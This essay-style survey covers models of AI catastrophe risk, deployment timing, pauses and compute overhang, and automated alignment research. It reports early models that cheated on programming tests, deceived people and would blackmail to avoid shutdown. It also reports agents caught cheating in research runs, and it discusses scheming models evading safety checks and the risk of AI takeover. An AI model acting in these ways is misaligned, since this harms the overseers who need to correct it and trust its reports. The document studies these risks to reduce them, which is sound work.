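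Carlsmith places the critical try at the point when AI could first disempower humanity if it tried. A single AI might have that power, or several might have it only if they worked together. Many AIs might also seek power without coordinating. In that case, people may regain control in time if escapes come six months apart, but may not if they come a few days apart. A graded hazard fits these scattered escapes better than a threshold does, though a threshold works well for a single AI that can take over alone.

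Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also describe dangers that have no single test. Successive disruptions could weaken society's ability to respond until society collapses, or people could gradually hand over power to AI systems that each do what their users want. These dangers can arise long after developers build the first AI that matches humans in every field.

In his comment, Marks described a graded alternative in which each level of capability brings some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and preparation with weaker AI can lower that probability substantially. He expects a limited number of these rounds, ending either in catastrophe or with AI that can handle everything that follows. If the rounds never ended, the risk per round would have to shrink quickly to keep catastrophe from becoming certain. Another commenter pointed out that independent risks proportional to 1/n in round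 n are too large for this. Risks of 0.01/n add up without limit, while risks of 0.01/n² add up to less than 0.0165, which gives an overall chance of catastrophe of about 1.6 percent.

Developers can also use several imperfect safeguards together. A 2025 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog recommends about half a dozen checks, which it calls "bumpers", so that developers can catch a failed attempt to align a model and try again. If each check misses half of all dangerous models and the misses are independent, each check halves the hazard, and all six together miss only one dangerous model in 64. The post acknowledges that repeated use of the same tests favours models that pass them without being safe, and that a misaligned model might try to defeat the checks. Six checks give no more protection than one against a model that can defeat them all with the same trick.

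### Whether "solved" is the right word

Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem* counts the problem as solved only if people can obtain a significant part of superintelligent AI's benefits. Under this definition, people can avoid catastrophe without solving the problem. Carlsmith uses "costly non-failure" for outcomes in which people keep control but give up some of the main benefits, for example by not building superintelligent agents. A pass-or-fail model that equates "unsolved" with "catastrophe" omits these outcomes.

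Some researchers think "solved" is the wrong word. People care whether the first rocket to the Moon arrives, and it would be odd to ask whether engineers had "solved rocket alignment" before launch. One alternative is to measure the share of AI-controlled resources that ends up serving human purposes. This would grade the outcome itself, whereas all four measures above grade only what leads up to a catastrophe that either happens or does not.

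### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Measured alignment improved by degrees during 2025, after a bad start. Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) reports that several early models trained heavily by trial and error cheated on programming tests or deceived people, and most of them would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, compared later models by having one AI try to provoke bad behaviour and another judge the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, was much better aligned than the Claude models released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. Fairly simple additions to the training data nearly eliminated one kind of misbehaviour, which included blackmail.

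Some researchers have sharply lowered their estimates of the danger. According to Transformer, David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent in January 2026. On the graded measure, halving the hazard would now lower the probability of extinction by about 3 percentage points, compared with about 19 under his earlier estimate. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. That conclusion makes sense if existing methods will solve the problem, but at Dalrymple's new estimate, another halving of the hazard would still prevent extinction in about one case in 30.

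Leike warned that this progress came "on easy mode", because people could still read and understand what the models did. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, makes the same point about the most worrying kinds of failure. In early 2024 Hubinger had put the chance of catastrophe from three possible causes at 5–10, 10–15 and 20–25 percent. By late 2025 he had lowered the first estimate, for misalignment from training on text alone, to 1–5 percent. The third was for training AI to pursue goals in the world over long periods, such as running a company, which can reward seeking power and hiding misalignment. Developers had done little such training by late 2025, so the good results gave little evidence about its risks.

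*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) uses graphs to illustrate its author's impressions. It argues that by March 2026, people could arguably no longer supervise models reliably, but alignment was still improving, partly because models rarely schemed or colluded and could therefore monitor one another. However, alignment was not improving fast enough to match the rising stakes. If models began to scheme, people would struggle to measure their alignment at all, and steady improvement on tests could hide an abrupt failure.

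Hubinger proposes to study this possibility with "model organisms", AI models that researchers deliberately make misaligned. Because the researchers know what is wrong with each model, they can check whether a safety method still works when the model's behaviour no longer reveals the problem.

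## Finding the best time to deploy when waiting makes AI safer

In a deadline model, dangerous capability arrives whether or not safety research is ready. In a deployment-timing model, one decision-maker can already build a superintelligence and chooses when to deploy it. Waiting, like a later deadline, allows more safety research but prolongs people's exposure to other dangers. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) credits Binder (2021) with a minimal model of this choice. Binder's decision-maker aims only to maximise the chance that humanity survives and ends up with an aligned superintelligence.

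### A rule for when to stop waiting

Let P(t) be the chance that a superintelligence deployed at time t is aligned, and let δ be the background extinction rate, the yearly hazard from everything else. Humanity survives until t with probability e^(−δt), so the overall chance of success is

W(t) = e^(−δt) × P(t)

Waiting a little longer raises P at a rate P′, but loses a fraction δ of the whole chance per year. W therefore keeps rising as long as P′/P is larger than δ, and the best time to deploy is when

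P′/P = δ

The decision-maker should deploy once the proportional yearly gain in the chance of success has fallen to the background extinction rate. Because the gain is proportional, the same improvement counts for more when success is unlikely. A year that raises the chance from 5 to 6 percent is a 20 percent gain, but a year that raises it from 95 to 96 percent is only about a 1 percent gain.

In Binder's example, the risk from deployment falls by 10 percent a year and the background risk is 0.1 percent a year. Write R for the deployment risk, 1 − P, and r for the continuous rate at which it shrinks. Then P′ = rR, and the rule becomes

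R = δ / (δ + r)

If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, then r = −ln 0.9, or 0.105, and the decision-maker should deploy when the risk reaches 0.001/0.106, or about 1 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, that takes 38 years. The chance that other dangers cause extinction in the meantime is just under 4 percent, and the overall chance of success is 95 percent, compared with 50 percent for deploying immediately.

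If the background risk never falls below some positive level, waiting forever means certain extinction, so the decision-maker should eventually deploy, however dangerous the system is. The longest wait that could make sense is ln(1/P)/δ, where P is today's chance of success, because even perfect safety would not make up for the background risk of a longer wait. With a 50 percent chance today and a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, that limit is 693 years. The rule can mislead if safety research stalls for a few years before a breakthrough, because P′/P drops below δ during the stall and a decision-maker who looks only at the current year deploys too soon.

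The best time to deploy depends on whose survival counts. A government that fears nuclear war and cares mostly about its own survival might put the background risk at 1 percent a year. It would then deploy at a risk of about 9 percent, which is why Binder warned that spreading safety techniques could sometimes raise the total danger.

### Counting the lives of people now alive

Bostrom's paper judges when to deploy by the interests of people who already exist, rather than by humanity's survival. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could produce treatments that stop ageing. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

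He starts with a choice between launching immediately and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, they would live for about 1,400 more years. With a probability x that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97 percent, but that limit depends on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

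The next version lets the decision-maker wait while safety improves. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40, or 2.5 percent), m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400) and p the risk of catastrophe at launch, which shrinks at rate r. In a year of waiting, a person has a probability m₀ of dying, and so of missing a launch worth (1 − p) × 1,400 years. In exchange, the launch risk falls by rp, and the person gains a year of ordinary life. The costs and gains balance when

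p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Apart from the small m₁, this is Binder's formula with a personal death rate of 2.5 percent a year in place of the extinction rate of 0.1 percent. This is the main difference between the two models. When safety improves by 10 percent a year, using the higher rate raises the acceptable risk from about 1 percent to 19 percent.

The waiting times below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the second column follows from the formula.

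| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20 percent | Wait if risk starts at 50 percent | Wait if risk starts at 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 percent | None | None | None |
| 1 percent | 69 percent | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10 percent | 19 percent | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50 percent | 3.4 percent | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
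| 90 percent | 1.0 percent | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. When progress is slow, more people die during a year of waiting than the reduction in risk is expected to save. When progress is fast, waiting is well worthwhile at first, but the risk soon becomes so low that waiting longer barely reduces it. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the best choice is to launch immediately if the risk falls by less than 2.3 percent a year. The longest optimal wait is 9.6 years, when the risk falls by between 7 and 8 percent a year.

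An early launch is safe only when safety progress is fast. In that case, the decision-maker launches after 1.7 years at a 1 percent risk. A decision-maker who launches immediately accepts a 50 percent risk because safety will not improve much soon.

### Discounting and the quality of life

These results assume that a year of life in the 30th century is worth as much as next year. Bostrom also considers people who care less about the distant future, using a discount rate of 3 percent a year. At that rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk in the choice between deploying now and never deploying falls from 97 percent to 44 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, discounting raises the best wait from zero to 29 years.

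A better life after launch has the opposite effect. If people discount at 3 percent but expect life to be twice as good afterwards, that 29-year wait disappears again. With safety improving by 10 percent a year, the wait from an initial risk of 50 percent falls from 11.3 years to 6.7. This effect is limited because people have to survive the launch to enjoy the better life. With 10 percent progress, even an infinitely good future does not justify launching immediately if the risk is above 34 percent. When the difference in quality is large enough, discounting starts to favour an earlier launch, since impatient people want the better life soon.

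Most people would also refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying now. Bostrom represents this risk aversion with a utility function in which each extra year of life adds less than the one before. This feature also matters greatly in the economist Charles Jones's work on AI and growth. When the function's curvature is set to a value typical of health studies, the wait rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years, and the risk at launch is about 21 percent. Risk aversion changes the wait by a year or two, much less than a change in the discount rate or the speed of safety research can.

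### The dispute over what the model leaves out

The most common objection is that the model gives no weight to future generations. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom finds this especially striking because Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future matters enormously. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a tiny chance of immortality.

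Bostrom replied that he does not endorse this standpoint as the whole of ethics, but thinks it is worth studying separately because it may be part of a more plausible view. He also argued that governments give far more weight to their current citizens than to people who might live thousands of years from now. Haggstrom does not accept this defence, and holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this analysis first and leaving the one that includes future people for later.

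Another commenter measured how much the omission matters by recalculating the waits for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait for a self-interested person is 8 months, which gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years. The less selfish person waits 11 years and still has a life expectancy of 1,008 years. By then the risk at launch has fallen to about 6 percent, a third of what the self-interested person accepts. Even slight concern for future people therefore undermines the case for hurrying, at least when safety is improving at a reasonable speed.

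Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can also stand for the share of people a launch is expected to kill. A 97 percent chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to the certain death of 97 percent of people, followed by very long lives for the rest. One critic pointed out that almost everyone would find the second case horrifying, and that the first is arguably worse because it probably leaves no survivors to rebuild. Bostrom answered that his simple test shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when its risk is acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing a technology to develop, even if the expected number of deaths is the same.

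An average also hides conflicts between people over when to launch. With a starting risk of 50 percent, 10 percent progress and no discounting, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with 10 years left to live should want to launch after about 4 months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier date, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. The opposite follows if a life of about 70 years is already complete and further years add little, since the young then have the most to lose. Bostrom rejects that view, arguing that extra years seem less valuable today mainly because of the illness and loneliness of old age, which superintelligence might remove.

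People also want things that life-years do not measure. In a comment on the paper, Jan Kulveit wrote that people want happy lives for their children, the survival of the world and a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that people also want their parents to live, which favours an earlier launch, so concern for children and concern for parents may roughly cancel out. He thought AI could make the world easier to understand. He conceded that the wish for the world to survive needs the separate analysis he had postponed.

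Haggstrom doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for a chance to live to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches a superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that a patient can make the final decision about surgery and still benefit from an analysis of the risks. But that answer works only if someone can ask the patient, and the model has a single decision-maker acting for eight billion people.

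Other objections concern the range of outcomes. One commenter feared that whoever controls a superintelligence could keep everyone else in permanent servitude, an outcome worse than death. Bostrom's models give catastrophe a value of zero. If catastrophe instead counted as 1,400 years of suffering, each as bad as an ordinary year is good, the highest acceptable risk in the first test would fall from 97 percent to 49 percent.

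Several commenters also asked why medicine could not extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress on ageing would be a good reason to wait longer. In his undiscounted formula, if medicine alone lowered m₀ to m₁, the acceptable risk would be zero. But he expects such progress to be slow, and notes that people might still want to launch eventually for a better life.

Bostrom does not use his calculations to recommend a policy. Nobody controls the launch date the way the model assumes, and he warns that a badly designed pause could drive development to less careful countries or turn into a permanent ban.

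### Learning how dangerous the technology is

In the models so far, the decision-maker knows the risk exactly. In practice, waiting may be valuable because people learn how large the risk is, even if waiting does nothing to reduce it. In one of Bostrom's later models, the initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent. Each time safety work cuts the risk by another 20 percent, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. If they ran the first test before doing any safety work, a pass would lower the average estimate of the risk from 50 percent to about 20, and a failure would raise it to about 80.

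With such tests, the best plan is to decide when to launch based on the results instead of fixing a date in advance. Bostrom compared the two approaches in eight scenarios in which safety research speeds up once the finished system is available to study and later slows down. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 percent to 20.6. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk from 15.4 percent to 16.9, because systems that pass can launch sooner. The decision-maker gains in both cases, though by less than 4 percent, partly because the tests are infrequent and do not reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

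Bostrom's decision-maker launches everything at once, but most technologies spread gradually, and people learn about them partly by using them. Suppose, as an invented example, that a technology is worth 100 if it is safe and −300 if it is dangerous, that there is a 20 percent chance it is dangerous, and that nobody can withdraw it after deployment. Deploying it fully now is worth 20 on average. If a year of study would reveal whether it is safe and the delay loses 5 percent of the benefits, waiting is worth 76 (80 percent of 95). If only use can reveal whether it is safe, waiting is pointless, but deploying a tenth now and deciding about the rest in a year is worth about 70.

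Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, call these two ways of learning "by waiting" and "by doing". They place the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) among those who have modelled only learning by waiting, which is the case for gradual adoption in which information arrives simply with the passage of time. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model combines the two. In each period, a company decides how far to scale up a technology and cannot reverse its choice. A regulator wants to limit the danger, but the company may know more than the regulator, and may gain more from success or suffer less from harm than society does.

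Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, a ceiling on how far the company can scale up by each date. The regulator moves the ceiling as new evidence arrives and charges the company nothing for staying below it. The regulator sets the ceiling by working out how quickly it would scale up the technology itself, using only what it knows. They prove that no other policy, including a tax, gives a better worst-case result, whatever the company knows and however its interests differ from society's within the limits of the model.

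Part of the proof is simple. The company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, in which case the regulator can do no better than choose the path itself, so no policy can guarantee more than that. The speed limit guarantees at least that much. A company that wants to go faster has to follow the regulator's path. The company is keener on the technology than society is, so any reason strong enough to make it go slower also makes going slower better for society.

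They also show that, with a finite number of technology levels, this is the only one of the policies with such a guarantee that the regulator would never later have reason to replace. This matters because a company that expects the rules to change may alter its behaviour to influence the new ones.

In the main model, the regulator can only learn about the danger. The results still hold in an extension where safety research can make a dangerous technology safe, but is less likely to succeed at larger scales. A low limit then reveals the danger and gives researchers time to remove it. The theorems show what kind of rule to use but not how fast the limit should rise. To decide that, a regulator still has to estimate how quickly safety improves, as Binder's and Bostrom's decision-makers do.

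### The value of faster safety research

The same formulas show how much a decision-maker gains from faster safety research. In Binder's example, doubling the speed of research makes the risk fall by 19 percent a year instead of 10. From a starting risk of 50 percent, the best wait drops from 38 years to 22, and the overall chance of failure falls from 4.6 percent to 2.7 percent. The benefit comes partly from a safer launch and partly from less time exposed to other dangers.

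The same change in Bostrom's undiscounted model shortens the wait from 9.4 years to 7.5, cuts the risk at launch from 19 percent to 10 percent and raises life expectancy from 910 years to 1,048. If the decision-maker kept to the original date, the risk would fall further, to 7 percent, but life expectancy would be 9 years lower because more people would die while waiting. Someone who cares mainly about extinction would prefer the later date, so the amount of safety that faster research produces can depend on what the decision-maker values.

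Faster research can also have no benefit. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, Bostrom's decision-maker launches immediately. Doubling the rate to 2 percent doesn't change that, because progress is still too slow to justify waiting. If earlier research had lowered the starting risk to 45 percent, however, life expectancy would be 70 years higher. When the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the decision-maker waits with either starting risk. The lower one then adds only 22 years, because it brings the launch forward by a year without changing the risk at launch.

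## Letting safety progress depend on capability progress

In the simplest models of deployment timing, safety improves by a fixed percentage each year, whatever AI systems exist. Many researchers think safety progress depends on having more capable models to work with. If so, slowing capability also slows safety. A modeller can allow for this by splitting the growth of safety knowledge, S, into two parts:

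dS/dt = s₀ + s₁ × dF/dt

Here s₀ is what researchers learn per year from time alone, for example through theory or experiments on existing models. The other coefficient, s₁, is what they learn from each unit of capability, F, because a stronger model shows them things that a weaker one could not. Dividing by the speed of capability progress, v = dF/dt, gives the safety gained per unit of capability:

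dS/dF = s₀/v + s₁

Halving v doubles s₀/v and leaves s₁ unchanged, so slowing down makes AI of a given capability safer only through s₀.

Suppose capability takes two years to rise from 0 to 1 at full speed. Safety research halves the hazard twice a year regardless of capability, and the rise in capability adds three more halvings, for a total of 4 + 3 = 7. If the same rise takes four years, the total is 8 + 3 = 11, and the final hazard is a sixteenth of what it would have been at full speed. But if all seven halvings come from the rise in capability, the total is seven at any speed, and a slowdown only adds state risk.

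### Models to study and models that do research

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe two reasons why safety research may depend on frontier models, the most capable models at the time. Researchers need to study them because results from weaker models may not carry over. Capable models can also do safety research themselves.

These reasons affect different terms in the equation. Researchers learn new things from studying a model when it arrives, which the s₁ term represents. A model that works as a researcher contributes for as long as people use it, so it raises s₀. If s₀ grows with capability, a month with a strong model produces more safety progress than a month with a weak one, so slowing down after strong models arrive becomes more valuable. This strengthens Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument against racing through each stage of development.

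Even if a model serves only as an object of study, researchers learn little from it without time to study it. If new models arrive faster than researchers can examine them, s₁ falls as v rises, so slowing down also helps by raising s₁.

Some protection hardly depends on frontier models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better AI cannot do much to speed up legislation, international agreements or changes in institutions. A modeller who counts only technical research therefore underestimates s₀.

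### Four objections under one name

In 2023, people debated whether governments should pause AI development, with some proposing a six-month pause. Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) set out much of the case against a pause. People often call this the overhang objection, but it combines four claims, and each requires a different change to the model.

Belrose argues that safety research stalls without stronger models, which would put s₀ close to zero during a pause. Belrose's evidence was the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on and produced mostly theory, much of which Belrose considers useless or misleading. Progress in 2025 partly supports the claim, since developers did not reduce the cheating and deception that Leike described until heavily trained models had shown such behaviour. But a commenter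 on Belrose's essay replied that other readers had already questioned the need for larger models, and that the claim would count against any slowdown, however well governments enforced it.

Another claim is that available computing power keeps growing during a pause, and developers can use all of it at once when the pause ends. Belrose expected the computing power that a dollar buys to keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021, which would make it 16 times as large after a decade. In the equation, v would jump at the end of the pause and s₀/v would shrink.

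Algorithms can also improve unseen under a limit on chips, because researchers who cannot train large models can still find better methods on small ones. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mentions an extreme case in which a pause lasts until people can run dangerous models on consumer hardware, where no government can control them.

Finally, a pause may let less careful developers catch up. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an overview of the 2023 debate, notes that the companies most likely to obey a pause are those that care most about safety. Belrose added that progress in countries outside the pause sets a deadline for ending it. This concern is about who builds the next system, and it can hold even if no chips accumulate during the pause.

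### A twelve-month pause, worked through

Suppose a company's computing power doubles every six months, its research speed is proportional to the square root of its computing power (an elasticity of one half), and a government pauses the company's capability research for a year. When the pause ends, the company has four times the computing power it had at the start, so research resumes at twice its former speed.

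The company would have reached that speed by then without a pause, but the pause changes how long it spends at each level of capability. After the twelve-month pause, it takes seven months to make the progress that it would otherwise have made in the first twelve. It finishes 19 months after the pause began instead of 12, so the delay has shrunk from twelve months to seven.

The delay keeps shrinking. If the company would have reached some level after t years without a pause, the pause delays it by

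log₂(1 + 2^(−t)) years

That is 3.9 months for the level it would have reached in two years, and 2.0 months for the three-year level.

If s₀ is constant, the pause still makes AI safer at every level, because the delay never quite reaches zero. The pause can backfire if research with later models is much more productive. At the one-year level, researchers have gained twelve months with the paused models and lost five with stronger ones, so they are worse off only if each lost month was worth more than 2.4 gained ones. At the two-year level, they have lost 8.1 months, and a ratio of 1.5 is enough to leave them worse off. The calculation leaves out Gan's concern that faster steps may themselves be more dangerous.

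Besides the growth rate and the elasticity, the case assumes that companies keep buying chips they cannot use for capability research, that the government lifts every restriction on the same day, and that researchers are still available to use the chips. If companies instead keep spending the same amount on computing power and only its price improves, at Belrose's rate, they have 32 percent more computing power after a year, and research resumes only 15 percent faster.

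A cap on chips or a slower restart preserves more of the delay. In the table, computing power doubles every six months after the pause unless the row gives another rule.

| Policy | Speed when research resumes | Time to make the next year's worth of progress |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | No interruption | 12 months |
| Pause, all chips released at once | 2 times the old speed | 7.0 months |
| Pause, with a cap that allows one doubling of chips | 1.4 times | 9.3 months |
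| Pause, with full use of the chips phased in over two years | Old speed | 10.6 months |
| Pause, with no growth in chips | Old speed | 12 months |

With the two-year phase-in, the computing power the company may use has to double every four months to catch up with the chips it owns. Belrose pointed out in 2023 that a gradual restart avoids a jump, but usable computing power still grows faster than it would have without a pause. A permanent limit on growth would prevent this faster growth too. Freezing the number of chips would not stop algorithms from improving. If better methods double what each chip can do during the pause, research resumes at 1.4 times its old speed even with no new chips.

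None of these policies slows a rival that doesn't join the pause. If a country leads by about a year, as the AI Futures Project estimated, a twelve-month pause on its own uses up the whole lead.

### Overhang in other technologies

In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023), Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a pause with an outside cause, such as a war or a ban, followed by rapid catch-up growth. He found no good example.

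Land speed records came closest to fitting the pattern. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, but engineers went on to develop jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and two years of very fast progress followed. The records never quite returned to their old trend, and progress soon stopped again. Readers discussing the article on LessWrong considered the US navy between the world wars as another possible case, but the other great powers' navies did not follow the same pattern.

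AI Impacts offers three explanations. First, governments rarely lift a ban completely. After scientists temporarily stopped experiments on recombinant DNA in 1974, strict guidelines replaced the ban, and the rules are still tighter than they were before 1974. Second, a ban drives away investors and, more slowly, talented people. Third, if AI companies are among the main buyers of chips, a pause reduces demand for chips and so the money available to develop better ones. Each explanation drops an assumption made in the twelve-month case.

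A reader of the AI Impacts article objected that most technologies are held back by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be held back by computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. Few technologies in the survey had an important input that improved so quickly, so the history is better evidence about how bans end than about how fast AI would advance after one. Heninger still considered overhang plausible, but not the most likely result of a pause.

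### Bostrom's phases

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* studies safety tests in eight scenarios that divide the time before deployment into phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most fields. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between that point and large-scale deployment. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at the start of Phase 2, because researchers can test the real system and use it in their own work. After that, the easiest discoveries run out.

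In his scenarios, the risk falls by 5 or 10 percent a year during Phase 1. In Phase 2 it falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for 3.6 months, then 25 percent for a year, then 5 or 10 percent a year for five years, and 2 percent a year after that. The first 16 months of Phase 2 cut the risk by 48 percent, while extending Phase 1 by ten years at 5 percent a year would cut it by only 40 percent. A short pause in Phase 2 can therefore reduce the risk more than a much longer one in Phase 1.

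In one scenario, AGI is five years away and safety improves by 5 percent a year until then. The best pause is about nine months if the risk of launching today is 20 percent, 1.3 years if it is 50 percent, and five years if it is 95 percent. Many of Bostrom's results are exactly 3.6 months or 1.3 years because progress slows at those points. If the death rate doubles when AGI becomes possible, for instance because other AI systems spread dangerous weapons, the best pause gets shorter. With an initial risk of 80 percent, it falls from 2.2 years to 1.3.

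Bostrom advises reaching AGI quickly and then slowing down before deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." The two parts of this advice need different justifications. In the same scenario with a 50 percent initial risk, a decision-maker who can also shorten Phase 1 skips its five years and launches after 1.3 years, at a risk of 26 percent instead of 20 percent. Bostrom's decision-maker accepts the added risk because many people now alive would die during the extra five years. Binder's decision-maker, who cares only about humanity's survival, would not, because five more years at a background risk of 0.1 percent a year reduce the chance of success by only about half a percent, much less than the six points of added risk. Both would still pause after AGI arrives.

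The model also assumes that the windfall is the same size no matter how quickly developers reach AGI. If researchers need the earlier years to build tools for examining the system, rushing through Phase 1 would also shrink the windfall.

Stopping at the right moment may be the hardest part. A commenter on Bostrom's paper compared the plan to accelerating towards a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing weakens the ability to hold capability back, so a swift approach could make the slow finish impossible. Bostrom thinks a pause by the leading developer is relatively attractive, since it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, which might be long enough for the 3.6-month pause but not the 16-month one. For a close race between the United States and China, he suggests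 that both might suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

The 2023 debate already included the idea of a late pause. *Pause For Thought* describes a "surgical pause", timed for when researchers have advanced models to experiment on. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again. One commenter on his paper thought this might have been true of a pause in 2023 but was unlikely for one in 2026.

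### AI systems as safety researchers

The value of a late pause depends on how much safety research AI systems can do, which researchers began to measure in 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The problem is a small-scale version of people supervising AI smarter than they are. On the study's scale, 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

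Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. The AI agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics, but only 0.47 on programming. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it did not significantly improve performance.

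The agents in the experiment did useful research by studying tiny models rather than a frontier model. The agents themselves were frontier models, which supports the idea that s₀ rises with capability. But the failure on Claude Sonnet 4 shows that lessons from small models may not carry over, which is why the equation includes s₁.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested a wider range of problems. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and giving in to users' mistaken beliefs. For all ten, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods the team tried on larger models still worked at up to 4.7 times the size.

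The team also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150. However, the researchers could not test and improve their ideas before submitting them, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. They also caught and excluded cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs.

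In both experiments, people had already decided what counted as success. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) acknowledges that the weak-to-strong problem was unusually easy to automate because it has one objective score. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) examined the creation of new benchmarks, which has no such score, and found that people still played a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. It also found that current agents are not good enough at finding where an AI has cheated. These results suggest that AI can greatly speed up the search for a method once a good test exists, but speeds up designing the test much less. Wen and colleagues expect test design to become the main bottleneck.

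*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the hardest safety tasks are ones that people judge badly, such as deciding what tests on today's models imply about a future model that nobody can safely test in full. AI systems that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice, and many copies of one model may share the same mistake. Later research normally exposes such errors, but here the first sign could be a catastrophe.

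Measured safety knowledge may therefore exceed real safety knowledge. If researchers believe they have halved the hazard twelve times, but four of those halvings did not happen, the hazard is 16 times what they think. Automation could widen this gap even while it raises s₀.

### When AI speeds up capability too

The same AI systems can also do capability research, and Anthropic's article says they already contribute to building their successors. Suppose AI multiplies the speed of time-based safety research by a and that of capability research by c. Then

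dS/dF = (a/c) × s₀/v + s₁

If a and c are equal, AI reaches a given capability sooner but is exactly as safe at that point as before. Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to expect c to be larger. Capability researchers can usually measure what they want to improve, so they can train a model, test it and adjust the training in a tight loop. Safety researchers more often have to rely on indirect evidence.

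In the example at the start of this section, two years of research produced four halvings from time and three from stronger models. Suppose AI triples the speed of safety research but makes capability research ten times as fast. The capability research that took two years now takes about ten weeks. Time then contributes 1.2 halvings instead of four, while stronger models still contribute three, so the total falls from 7 to 4.2. The final system is about seven times as dangerous as it would have been if AI had not sped up research.

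That result depends on how developers use the AI. If they use it for safety work and keep capability progress at its old speed, the same two years provide twelve halvings, for a total of 15. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a race to give developers a reason to spend most of their human and AI labour on capability instead.

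## Dividing computing power between safety research, capability research and customers

How a developer divides its computing power affects how fast safety and capability advance. Gan studies this choice for a single company in two papers from November 2026. In the paper on allocation, a regulator decides who should give up computing power for extra safety research. In the one on risk ceilings, the regulator promises to limit both the monthly danger and the delay. The two papers use the same model and most of the same numbers.

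### The worked example behind the model

The main numbers come from an AI Futures Project example covering the takeoff period, when capability rises from 0 to 1 on Gan's scale. At full speed, takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of an irreversible AI takeover. If the government capped each company's risk, as judged by independent assessors, the total might fall to about 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. A 40 percent risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51, or a little under 1 percent a month for each of three companies over 18 months. The group said it was "highly uncertain" about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

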